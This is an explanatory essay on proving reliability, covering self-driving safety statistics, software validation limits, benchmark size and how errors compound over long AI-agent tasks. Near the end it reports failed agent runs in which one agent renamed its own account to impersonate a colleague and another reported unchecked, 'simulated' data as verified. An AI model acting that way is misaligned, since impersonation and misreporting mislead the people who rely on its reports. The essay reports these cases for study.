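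Suppose 50 new types of situation appear each year, and the company can fix a type only after one of its cars has failed at it. The service will then have at least 50 failures a year from these situations, however good its engineers are. A bigger fleet lowers the failure rate per mile, because each fix applies to every car and the 50 failures are spread over more miles.

Expansion has a similar effect, because new places and conditions bring new types of failure. Dolgov told Collison that Waymo could not put the driving system it uses in San Francisco on the streets of London without first collecting data there, adapting the system and validating it. He said winter weather affects everything from heating and cleaning the sensors to steering on slippery roads.

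### Can one improvement remove many failures?

Everything so far assumes that engineers find and fix failures one type at a time. If a single improvement can remove thousands of types, System B no longer takes so long to improve, and the long tail may be much less of an obstacle than the arithmetic suggests. Developers can attempt this in several ways.

The simplest way to speed this up is to drive more. Waymo's cars were covering over 4 million driverless miles a week when Dolgov spoke to Collison. At that rate, 23 million miles takes about six weeks, compared with 23 years for a small test fleet. But a company can run a driverless fleet that large only after its cars are good enough to be on the road, so the extra driving speeds up the later nines and does little for the early ones.

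Tesla has gathered its miles in cars that customers supervise. Waymo's head of AI foundations, Srikanth Thirumalai, called trying to turn such a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Dolgov argues that the hardest parts of driverless operation are very different from those of driver assistance, though he accepts that some of the work carries over.

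Simulation addresses the curse of rarity more directly. Buteau reports that Waymo's engineers used to turn each cautious takeover by a test driver into hundreds or thousands of simulated variations. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, 1,000 variations of it give the model as many examples as 10 billion miles of driving would.

Waymo now trains three large models from a shared base: a driver, a simulator that generates realistic scenes and the behaviour of other road users, and a critic that picks out interesting events and scores the driving. The driver can practise in the simulator and learn from the critic's scores. Generating full camera images for every practice run would take a great deal of computation, so the system can also simulate a simpler description of the scene, with objects, roads, signs and speed limits.

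Variations on a known event don't help System B with its 9,900 undiscovered types. Generated scenes might help, if the generator can produce plausible situations that no car has recorded. According to Summify, Waymo's generator uses technology from Google DeepMind to create realistic scenes that engineers can control. But it is hard to know whether the scenes are right. If a simulator gets the grip of a wet road wrong, the driver will practise the same mistake thousands of times. The founders of Applied Intuition, which makes vehicle simulation software, told the podcast Latent Space that no simulator perfectly represents the real world and that testing on real roads will never disappear.

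General-purpose models are the most ambitious remedy, if they have as much common sense as Patel supposes. Dolgov said Waymo had taken a general model that handles images and text, trained it to produce a driving path instead of words, and found that it drove "pretty darn well" in normal conditions. He also said it was "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. The general model made the demonstration far less work, but a large gap to deployment remained.

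He was more positive about using general knowledge inside Waymo's full system, reporting strong results in situations for which the car had few or no examples. He also described a car in San Francisco that slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. The engineers first suspected a coincidence, but found that laser pulses had bounced under the bus and picked up faint movements of the person's feet, from which the model had inferred that a pedestrian was there. One anecdote is little evidence of how often this happens, but nobody had to write a specific fix for this case.

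The strongest evidence for the reply is how quickly Waymo expanded. It took about eight years after its first driverless operation to reach public riders in four cities, then opened four more cities in one day in 2026. That would have been impossible or reckless if every city had its own long list of failures to fix one by one.

Waymo's safety figures do not suggest recklessness. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claimed more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. By the time of Dolgov's Y Combinator talk, the claim was 17 times fewer, over more than 220 million miles. Both figures are the company's own, and serious crashes are rare enough that chance could shift the ratio. Still, if Waymo had been meeting many new failures in new cities, the ratio would probably have fallen.

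Companies disagree about how much of a self-driving system general models can replace. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on single neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest head start, and considered the debate unsettled.

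Improving the model can't fix some failures, because the car never received the information it needed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) starts with the claim that a car needs several kinds of sensor, which is also a criticism of Tesla's reliance on cameras. In dense fog, a camera may not detect the car ahead, while radar still can. If Waymo is right, a company with the wrong sensors could improve its software for years without adding another nine of reliability.

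## How much evidence does it take to show that a system is reliable enough?

After a company has fixed most of its system's failures, it still has to show that few enough remain. This takes longer for a better system, because testers estimate reliability mainly by counting failures, and a better system fails less often.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets 300 test cases right in a row. It might be perfect, or it might fail once in 1,000 cases and have been lucky. The testers can still work out how high its failure rate could be before a clean run became implausible. If the system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. They then look for the *p* that makes this chance 5%:

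(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (99% reliable) | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 (99.9%) | 3,000 | 1 month |
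| 1 in 10,000 (99.99%) | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 8,200 years |

Even if Karpathy is right that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of engineering work, proving each one takes ten times as many trials as proving the one before.

The 95% is the chance that the test catches a system that fails in exactly 1% of cases, not the chance that a system that passes is reliable enough. Such a system will still get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20, so if 20 companies each test one, on average one of them will pass. The test also fails many systems that are reliable enough. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the testers need about 475 trials in total instead of 300 to support the same claim, and if it fails twice,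 they need about 630.

The trials also have to resemble real use. A car that drives 300 million miles on dry motorways has proved very little about snow.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. That was too few miles to compare the cars with human drivers on injuries or deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles would be enough. For human drivers, it uses the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The years in the table are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

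| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car's rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million | 65 million |

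The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It is a minimum, since a single death would increase the number of miles required.

The 8.8-billion-mile figure comes from the random variation in counts of rare events. A count of *x* deaths typically varies by about the square root of *x*, so the relative error shrinks only as the count grows. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and a car as safe as a human driver would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

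To show that the car is better than a human driver, the company needs a difference larger than this random variation. Kalra and Paddock's formula is

miles needed = *d* × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*h* − *d*))²

Here *h* is the human death rate per mile and *d* is the car's. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, a small improvement takes far more miles to prove than a large one. If the car is 5% safer than a human driver instead of 20%, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. If it is twice as safe, the distance falls to about 1.1 billion miles.

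The same formula shows that reliability is much easier to prove in ordinary office work. In the earlier example with $10,000 errors, the machine had to get less than about 2.05% of cases wrong. To show that the machine meets this threshold, the company needs about 3,000 checked cases if the real error rate is 1.5%, and about 56,000 if it is 1.9%. A service that handles 10,000 cases a day reaches 56,000 within a week, although somebody still has to check them.

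Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that lowered their estimate of the test miles required. They treated the human death rate as exactly known and constant, though it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They still concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling cars, and would need other methods, such as simulation, as well as pilot projects.

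Their fleet of 100 cars was larger than any that existed then, but it now looks small. At Waymo's pace of 4 million driverless miles a week, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that people might not be able to gauge safety accurately "until many, many autonomous vehicles hit the roads". Expanding gradually partly solves this problem. Even if a new driverless car were ten times as deadly as a human driver, a company would expect only about 0.11 deaths in the first million miles. The company would learn almost nothing about the death rate from those miles, but it would learn something about minor crashes, which could help it decide whether to drive the next ten million.

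### Why testing cannot prove one failure in a billion hours

Software engineers had reached similar conclusions in the 1990s, when aircraft makers were handing critical functions to computers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait over a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

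Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether testers could save time by tracking how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, and projecting the trend forward. In one of six programs from an experiment whose data they used, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

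Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit with a different argument. They concluded that someone with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore has to observe a billion hours without failure first. By the same formula, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 95% chance of lasting only about another 53.

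They also gave figures on the slow removal of errors that Karpathy and Dolgov describe. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time between failures grew 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

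Other kinds of evidence, such as a development method's track record, can help, but less than an engineer might hope. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the estimated chance that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%, which is barely more than one nine.

Faster computers have since made long tests much easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing, but pointed out that this shifts the doubt to the simulator and to whatever decides if an answer is correct. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For systems whose requirements exceed that limit, they suggested that society could openly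 decide to accept the risk of a looser requirement at first.

### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Waymo reached statistically significant results much sooner than the RAND figures for deaths suggest because it counted more common events. The table above shows about 70 reported injuries for every death, so a comparison of injuries needs about one-seventieth of the miles.

*Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) covered the first million rider-only miles, with no reported injuries. This was encouraging but inconclusive. Waymo later estimated that human drivers have 2.8 injury crashes per million miles in the places where it operates. At that rate, human drivers would also go a million miles without an injury crash about 6% of the time.

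Kusano and colleagues found that 7.1 million miles were enough to show that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers. The cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers, a reduction of 80%. Crashes reported to the police were 55% lower, and both reductions were statistically significant across all cities combined. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that by the end of 2024, Waymo had driven enough miles in Phoenix and San Francisco to compare its rate of crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag with that of human drivers.

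| Driverless miles | Event | Waymo's cars | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Crash with reported injury | 0 | About 3 |
| 7.1 million | Crash with reported injury | About 4 | About 20 |
| 7.1 million | Crash reported to police | About 15 | About 33 |
| 44 million | Crash with an airbag triggered | 13 | 78 |

The crash counts at 7.1 million miles are still small. With 20 injury crashes expected, one crash more or less changes the reduction by five percentage points. Waymo (2023) first announced reductions of 85% and 57%, which became 80% and 55% in the final version of the paper.

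The most common crashes, minor ones, turned out to be the least useful for comparison. Waymo has to report almost every contact to the government, including ones that would leave no visible mark, but people report far fewer. About 60% of US crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police. Kusano and colleagues had two benchmarks for how often human drivers have minor crashes in San Francisco. Adjusted police records gave about 10 crashes per million miles, while ride-hailing cars fitted with recording equipment gave about 65. They called the comparison of minor crashes inconclusive. Events are therefore useful for comparison only if they happen often enough to count and are serious enough that people record them.

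*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types. Collisions between vehicles at junctions fell most compared with human drivers, and no type was significantly more common. Splitting the crashes makes each count small again, which weakens the second result. If human drivers have a certain type of crash once in 20 million miles, they would have about three in 56.7 million on average, and even self-driving cars that had none would barely differ from them statistically.

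Waymo staff wrote these papers, but they relied on public crash reports that others can check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a 2024 comparison using liability insurance claims instead also found substantial reductions.

### Do fewer injuries mean fewer deaths?

The death rate equals the rate of injury crashes multiplied by the share of them that kill someone. A company that uses injuries as a stand-in for deaths assumes that this share is the same for its cars as for human drivers. Under that assumption, if Waymo's cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, they also cause 80% fewer deaths. But if their remaining crashes were five times as likely to kill someone, their death rate would be the same as that of human drivers.

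Kusano and colleagues warned that severe crashes often have different characteristics from mild ones, so a driverless car may affect them differently. The mix of crashes changes when software drives. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, records only one case of the car running into the back of another vehicle, and that was in a simulation of what would have happened without a safety driver. Such collisions are among the most common for human drivers and are often mild. A car that avoids mild crashes could have fewer crashes overall, but a larger share of them could be deadly.

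The share could also be lower for the software, because it does not drive drunk or speed, and both make crashes deadlier. But it could fail in ways that people rarely do, for example by not detecting an obstacle at all and hitting it without braking.

The best available check is whether the reduction in crashes holds for more severe crashes. Waymo's has held so far. It was 80% for injury crashes at 7.1 million miles and 83% for airbag crashes at 44 million miles, and the company has since claimed more than 90% for serious injuries. This trend makes a large reduction in deaths likely, but Waymo has not driven far enough to measure it, because human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths in the 271 million miles it had driven by mid-2026.

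### Software updates and old miles

All these totals combine miles driven by many versions of the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* acknowledges that its figures describe the system at one moment while the system keeps changing.

Littlewood and Strigini explained that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. To be sure that the program is at least as reliable as before, engineers would have to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Strictly, they would have to start this test again after every update.

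Suppose Waymo updated its software once a month while driving 4 million miles a week. Each version would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 48 injury crashes and 0.2 deaths over that distance. That is enough injury crashes to detect a large increase, but too few deaths to judge any version's fatality rate.

Adding old miles to new ones solves this only if the new version is at least as safe as the old. That is usually a reasonable guess, since engineers test each update in simulation before releasing it. But if the guess is wrong, the combined crash rate changes slowly. If earlier versions had 60 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and a faulty update doubled the rate for the next 2 million, the combined rate would rise only from 0.60 to 0.61 per million miles. To catch the fault, a regulator would have to look at the new version separately, with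 data from only a few crashes.

Kusano and colleagues accept that crash records cannot show whether an update is safe to release, because the records exist only after the release. A company has to predict the crash rate beforehand, by simulation and other methods, and later check the prediction against the real record.

### Why benchmarks cannot measure high reliability

Most AI systems have no track record comparable to the millions of miles that self-driving cars have driven. Buyers and forecasters judge them by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with an answer key. These benchmarks are too small to show high reliability. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 50 tasks shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 6%.

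Errors in the answer key set a second limit. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that is 99.9% reliable will score about 98.9%, and one that is 99.99% reliable will score about 99.0%. The second system fails a tenth as often but scores only about 0.1 percentage points higher. Adding more tasks doesn't widen this gap if the key is wrong equally often on them.

Real benchmarks can be much worse than that. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service, and 24 of its 50 airline tasks contained errors, according to Rabanser and colleagues. If every error led to a correct response being marked as a failure, a flawless agent would score 52%, and an agent could score higher only by repeating the answer key's mistakes. Testers can discard the faulty tasks, but a perfect score on the remaining 26 would rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

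Testers often run each task only once, which doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Two agents could each score 90% on 100 tasks, one because it always fails the same ten and the other because it has a 10% chance of failing any task. A company can keep the first away from the tasks it fails and rely on it for the rest. The second has only a 59% chance of completing a given task five times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues therefore run each task repeatedly and score consistency separately from accuracy. On their scale, an agent gets 1 for a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

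Repeated runs cannot replace additional tasks, however. Running 50 tasks 100 times each produces 5,000 results but covers only 50 situations, and a benchmark that small includes almost none of the rare cases.

Forecasts about AI agents run into this problem when they extend test results to very high success rates. Two ways of modelling how agents fail fit the existing results about equally well, but at a 99.9% success rate, one predicts that agents can handle tasks ten times as long as the other predicts. By a rough estimate, telling the two apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably unrelated to one another.

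## Do errors multiply over long tasks?

Most benchmarks use short tasks, but much of the work companies want AI agents to do takes hours and many steps. If one wrong step ruins the result, an agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most long tasks.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has a less than even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, its chance falls below even at 693 steps.

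Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the number of steps *H* at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*:

*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success drops below 50% | Steps at which success drops below 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 11 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 101 |

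Each extra nine of accuracy per step, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets an agent complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate. But with the same per-step accuracy, a company that needs 99% of tasks to succeed can give the agent only about a seventieth as many steps as one that accepts 50%.

Sinha and colleagues stress that small improvements per step also compound. An agent that completes 64-step tasks half the time needs to improve from 98.9% accuracy per step to 99.5% to complete 128-step tasks at the same rate. A single-step benchmark would show a gain of only about half a point, so they argue that such benchmarks understate progress on long tasks. However, the formula doesn't show how much work it takes to halve the error rate.

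It also assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that accuracy stays the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

They tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave a language model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. If its accuracy had stayed constant, it would have been about 95.5% or lower from the start, so the model must have become less accurate.

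To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model reads before it answers. Even with a flawless record, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. They became less accurate as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, and being larger did not protect a model. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect and lasted much longer, with the reasoning version of GPT-5 carrying out more than 2,100 steps. Adding up numbers is very different from ordinary office work, but the experiment shows that one error can make the next more likely.

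### From constant to falling hazard rates

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding idea to data from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and measured or estimated how long skilled people need for each. It then reported each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. METR (2026) points out that this length is measured in hours of human work, not in how long an AI system can work on its own.

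The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human work. Its chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

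Ord checked the idea of a constant hazard rate against METR's 80% horizons. If the rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were.

He also estimated how long reliability lags behind capability. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, which would cut the lag to about two years. At either pace, dependable work would come years after a good demonstration, even if progress did not slow.

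In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how parts wear out. It gives the chance of completing a task of length *t* as

e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*)

where *λ* sets the overall scale and *κ* sets the shape. If *κ* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If *κ* is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as in a machine that wears out. If it is below 1, the hazard rate falls.

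Hamilton found a *κ* below 1 for every model. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and the people in METR's tests had about 0.37. Each time the length of the task doubles, the hazard rate drops by about 24% at a *κ* of 0.6 and by about 35% at 0.37. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas AI models keep making random mistakes throughout. Newer and larger models had much lower hazard rates, but their *κ* was no closer to the human value.

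Ord then withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that Hamilton had convinced him because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. If *κ* is below 1, agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The shorter tasks matter more for deployment because an agent might do them reliably enough to work unsupervised.

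### How long a task can an eight-hour agent do reliably?

The table shows an imaginary agent's chance of success under three models, given a 50% horizon of eight hours. The first is Ord's constant hazard rate. The second is the logistic curve that METR uses, in which each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Here that factor is about 1.8, matching the average slope of 0.6 per doubling that METR found. The third is a Weibull curve with a *κ* of 0.6.

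| Length of task in human time | Constant hazard rate | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 30 minutes | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% |
| **Longest task at 99% success** | **7 minutes** | **2.4 minutes** | **25 seconds** |

On long tasks, the constant-hazard curve diverges from the logistic and Weibull curves. Those two stay within about three percentage points of each other from two hours to 32, but the task lengths at which they predict 99% success differ almost sixfold. The size of that gap depends on the slopes of the curves. In Ord's own comparison, the Weibull figure was a twentieth of the logistic one.

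All three figures are far below eight hours. Someone who takes "eight-hour horizon" to mean a dependable working day overestimates the length of dependable work by a factor of about 70 under the most generous curve and more than 1,000 under the least generous.

The shortest figure may be too pessimistic. With the human *κ* of 0.37, a person with an eight-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about a third of a second, which is absurd. So a Weibull curve that fits people well in the middle of the range is badly wrong for very short tasks, and the same may be true for AI agents.

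### Why the data fit several curves

METR has too few long tasks to settle the question. Its January 2026 update had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) measured how long people take for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take four.

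METR also tested how well different curves predict results they were not fitted to. It left out each family of similar tasks in turn, fitted the curves to the rest and used them to predict the results for the missing family. The Weibull curve, most versions of the logistic curve and a smoothed curve with no fixed formula did about equally well.

The curves give different estimates of high reliability on short tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and each such failure flattens the whole fitted curve. METR changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

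With the same allowances for error as in Kalra and Paddock's formula, distinguishing the logistic curve in the table from the Weibull one would take about 340 different one-minute tasks, which is more tasks than METR's whole suite contains.

### Easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard rate

Hamilton's result has another weakness, which Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper. METR's curve covers different tasks, some easier than others for their length. Mixing them can make the hazard rate seem to fall even if it is constant within each task.

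If some tasks are harder than others, an agent can seem to become steadier over longer tasks even when its hazard rate on each task is constant. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 72.9% of one-hour tasks and 58.3% of two-hour tasks, so the second hour seems to carry a 20% risk of failure. It completes 35.6% of eight-hour tasks and 34.0% of nine-hour tasks, so the ninth hour seems to carry a risk of only 4.5%. The apparent risk falls because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at these lengths, so almost all of its successes, and most of the remaining decline in its success rate, come from the easy ones.

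Zhao's November 2026 preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. A logistic curve as shallow as METR's average could come from tasks with constant, falling or even rising hazard rates. Testing more tasks of the same kind would not show which, because even a perfectly measured curve would fit all three.

Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent should pass both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it passes one attempt at a two-hour task, because each case contains two hours of risk. If the hazard rate rises as a task goes on, the agent should pass both one-hour attempts more often than the single two-hour attempt, since neither includes the riskier second hour.

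METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing at each moment, is not constant over a task. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. With a constant hazard rate, that length would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, the length at which a single attempt succeeds half the time. It was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so the agents were more consistent than a constant rate predicts. Zhao's own analysis of five leading models in METR's first set of results also counts against a constant or falling rate. In the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

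This is far from proof that hazard rates rise. Zhao's method assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data cannot confirm this because no task appears at two lengths. The method also assumes that separate runs are independent. Zhao accepts that the pattern might instead arise because the time a task takes humans is a loose guide to how difficult it is for an AI system.

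The length of a video can be a loose guide to how often a model will answer questions about it correctly. METR's 2025 comparison of domains reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long, and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If every two minutes of video carried the same risk of error, the model would have got only about 5% right at 30 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video. Errors can multiply over a task's steps, but extra minutes add risk only if they add steps.

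The dispute about hazard rates affects what a company should do about failures, but not the table of 99% horizons, which depends only on how often agents complete tasks of each length. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the company should split long tasks up or check the later work most carefully. If the tasks differ in difficulty, it should work out which ones the agent can do. Some evidence supports the second approach. Zhao reports a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases METR's agents either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. An agent may be reliable well beyond its average 99% horizon on the tasks it can do.

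### What happens inside failed runs

Under the formula *p*^*n*, the success rate falls most in the first few steps and then levels off. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) added subtasks to short jobs in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, and collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models. In these runs, by contrast, success rates held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply once the task passed a certain length. Web tasks reached this drop at shorter lengths than database and operating-system tasks.

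A sudden drop fits a rising hazard rate better than a constant one. But the longer tasks also needed more complicated plans, so length may be only part of the reason the agents failed. A language model used to classify the failed runs often attributed them to planning errors. On 40 of those runs, its classifications agreed closely with a human expert's, more closely than two human experts agreed with each other.

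In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They think the evidence suggests that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, with little in between. One of their examples is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model's memory of the conversation filling up.

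An agent that gets stuck in loops could have the same average success rate as one that makes scattered independent mistakes, but it would need different supervision. A reviewer may have to read everything to find a scattered mistake. A loop is easier to notice, and someone who notices it early can stop the run before it wastes more time or money.

In one run of a benchmark that simulates a software company, a single bad decision derailed the whole task. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. Instead of looking for Turner in the company chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Under the formula, this run counts as one or two early mistakes followed by dozens of correct steps, even though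 the agent was only waiting.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe that run and examine 95 other failed runs by teams of AI agents. They tried to find where each error entered, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and whether any agent reacted. In the larger of their two collections, the error typically entered after only 18% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

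The early errors look like evidence that the hazard rate falls during a task. If the rate were constant and the agents succeeded half the time, the typical failed run would go wrong about 41% of the way through. With a constant rate, it would go wrong 18% of the way through only if the agents failed about 98% of the time. But an agent can also carry on for a long time after its mistake, as the one in the chat did, which makes the mistake look earlier as a share of the run.

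Another reason for caution is that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did all the annotation, and no person checked a sample. In the runs where human labellers had marked a decisive point, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it 59% of the time, though Claude and the labellers were answering slightly different questions. The runs were also not a random sample.

The more serious limit is that the study included only failed runs. If agents often notice contrary evidence and correct themselves, many of the runs in which they did so would have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The study therefore supports the claim that agents in failed runs usually ignored the evidence, but it does not measure how often agents do so in general.

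Some of the failures had causes other than the agents' mistakes. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model supplier's content filter cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A formula based only on a model's accuracy would not account for these failures.

### Checking and voting

Errors multiply only if nobody corrects them. Suppose a task has ten stages and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, it completes the task correctly only 35% of the time. If a perfect test follows each stage and the agent repeats failed stages until they pass, it always completes the task correctly, with about 11% more work. If the test catches only half of the errors, the success rate is 58%.

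Voting can replace the test. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had solved it reliably with only five or six disks, and six disks take at least 63 moves.

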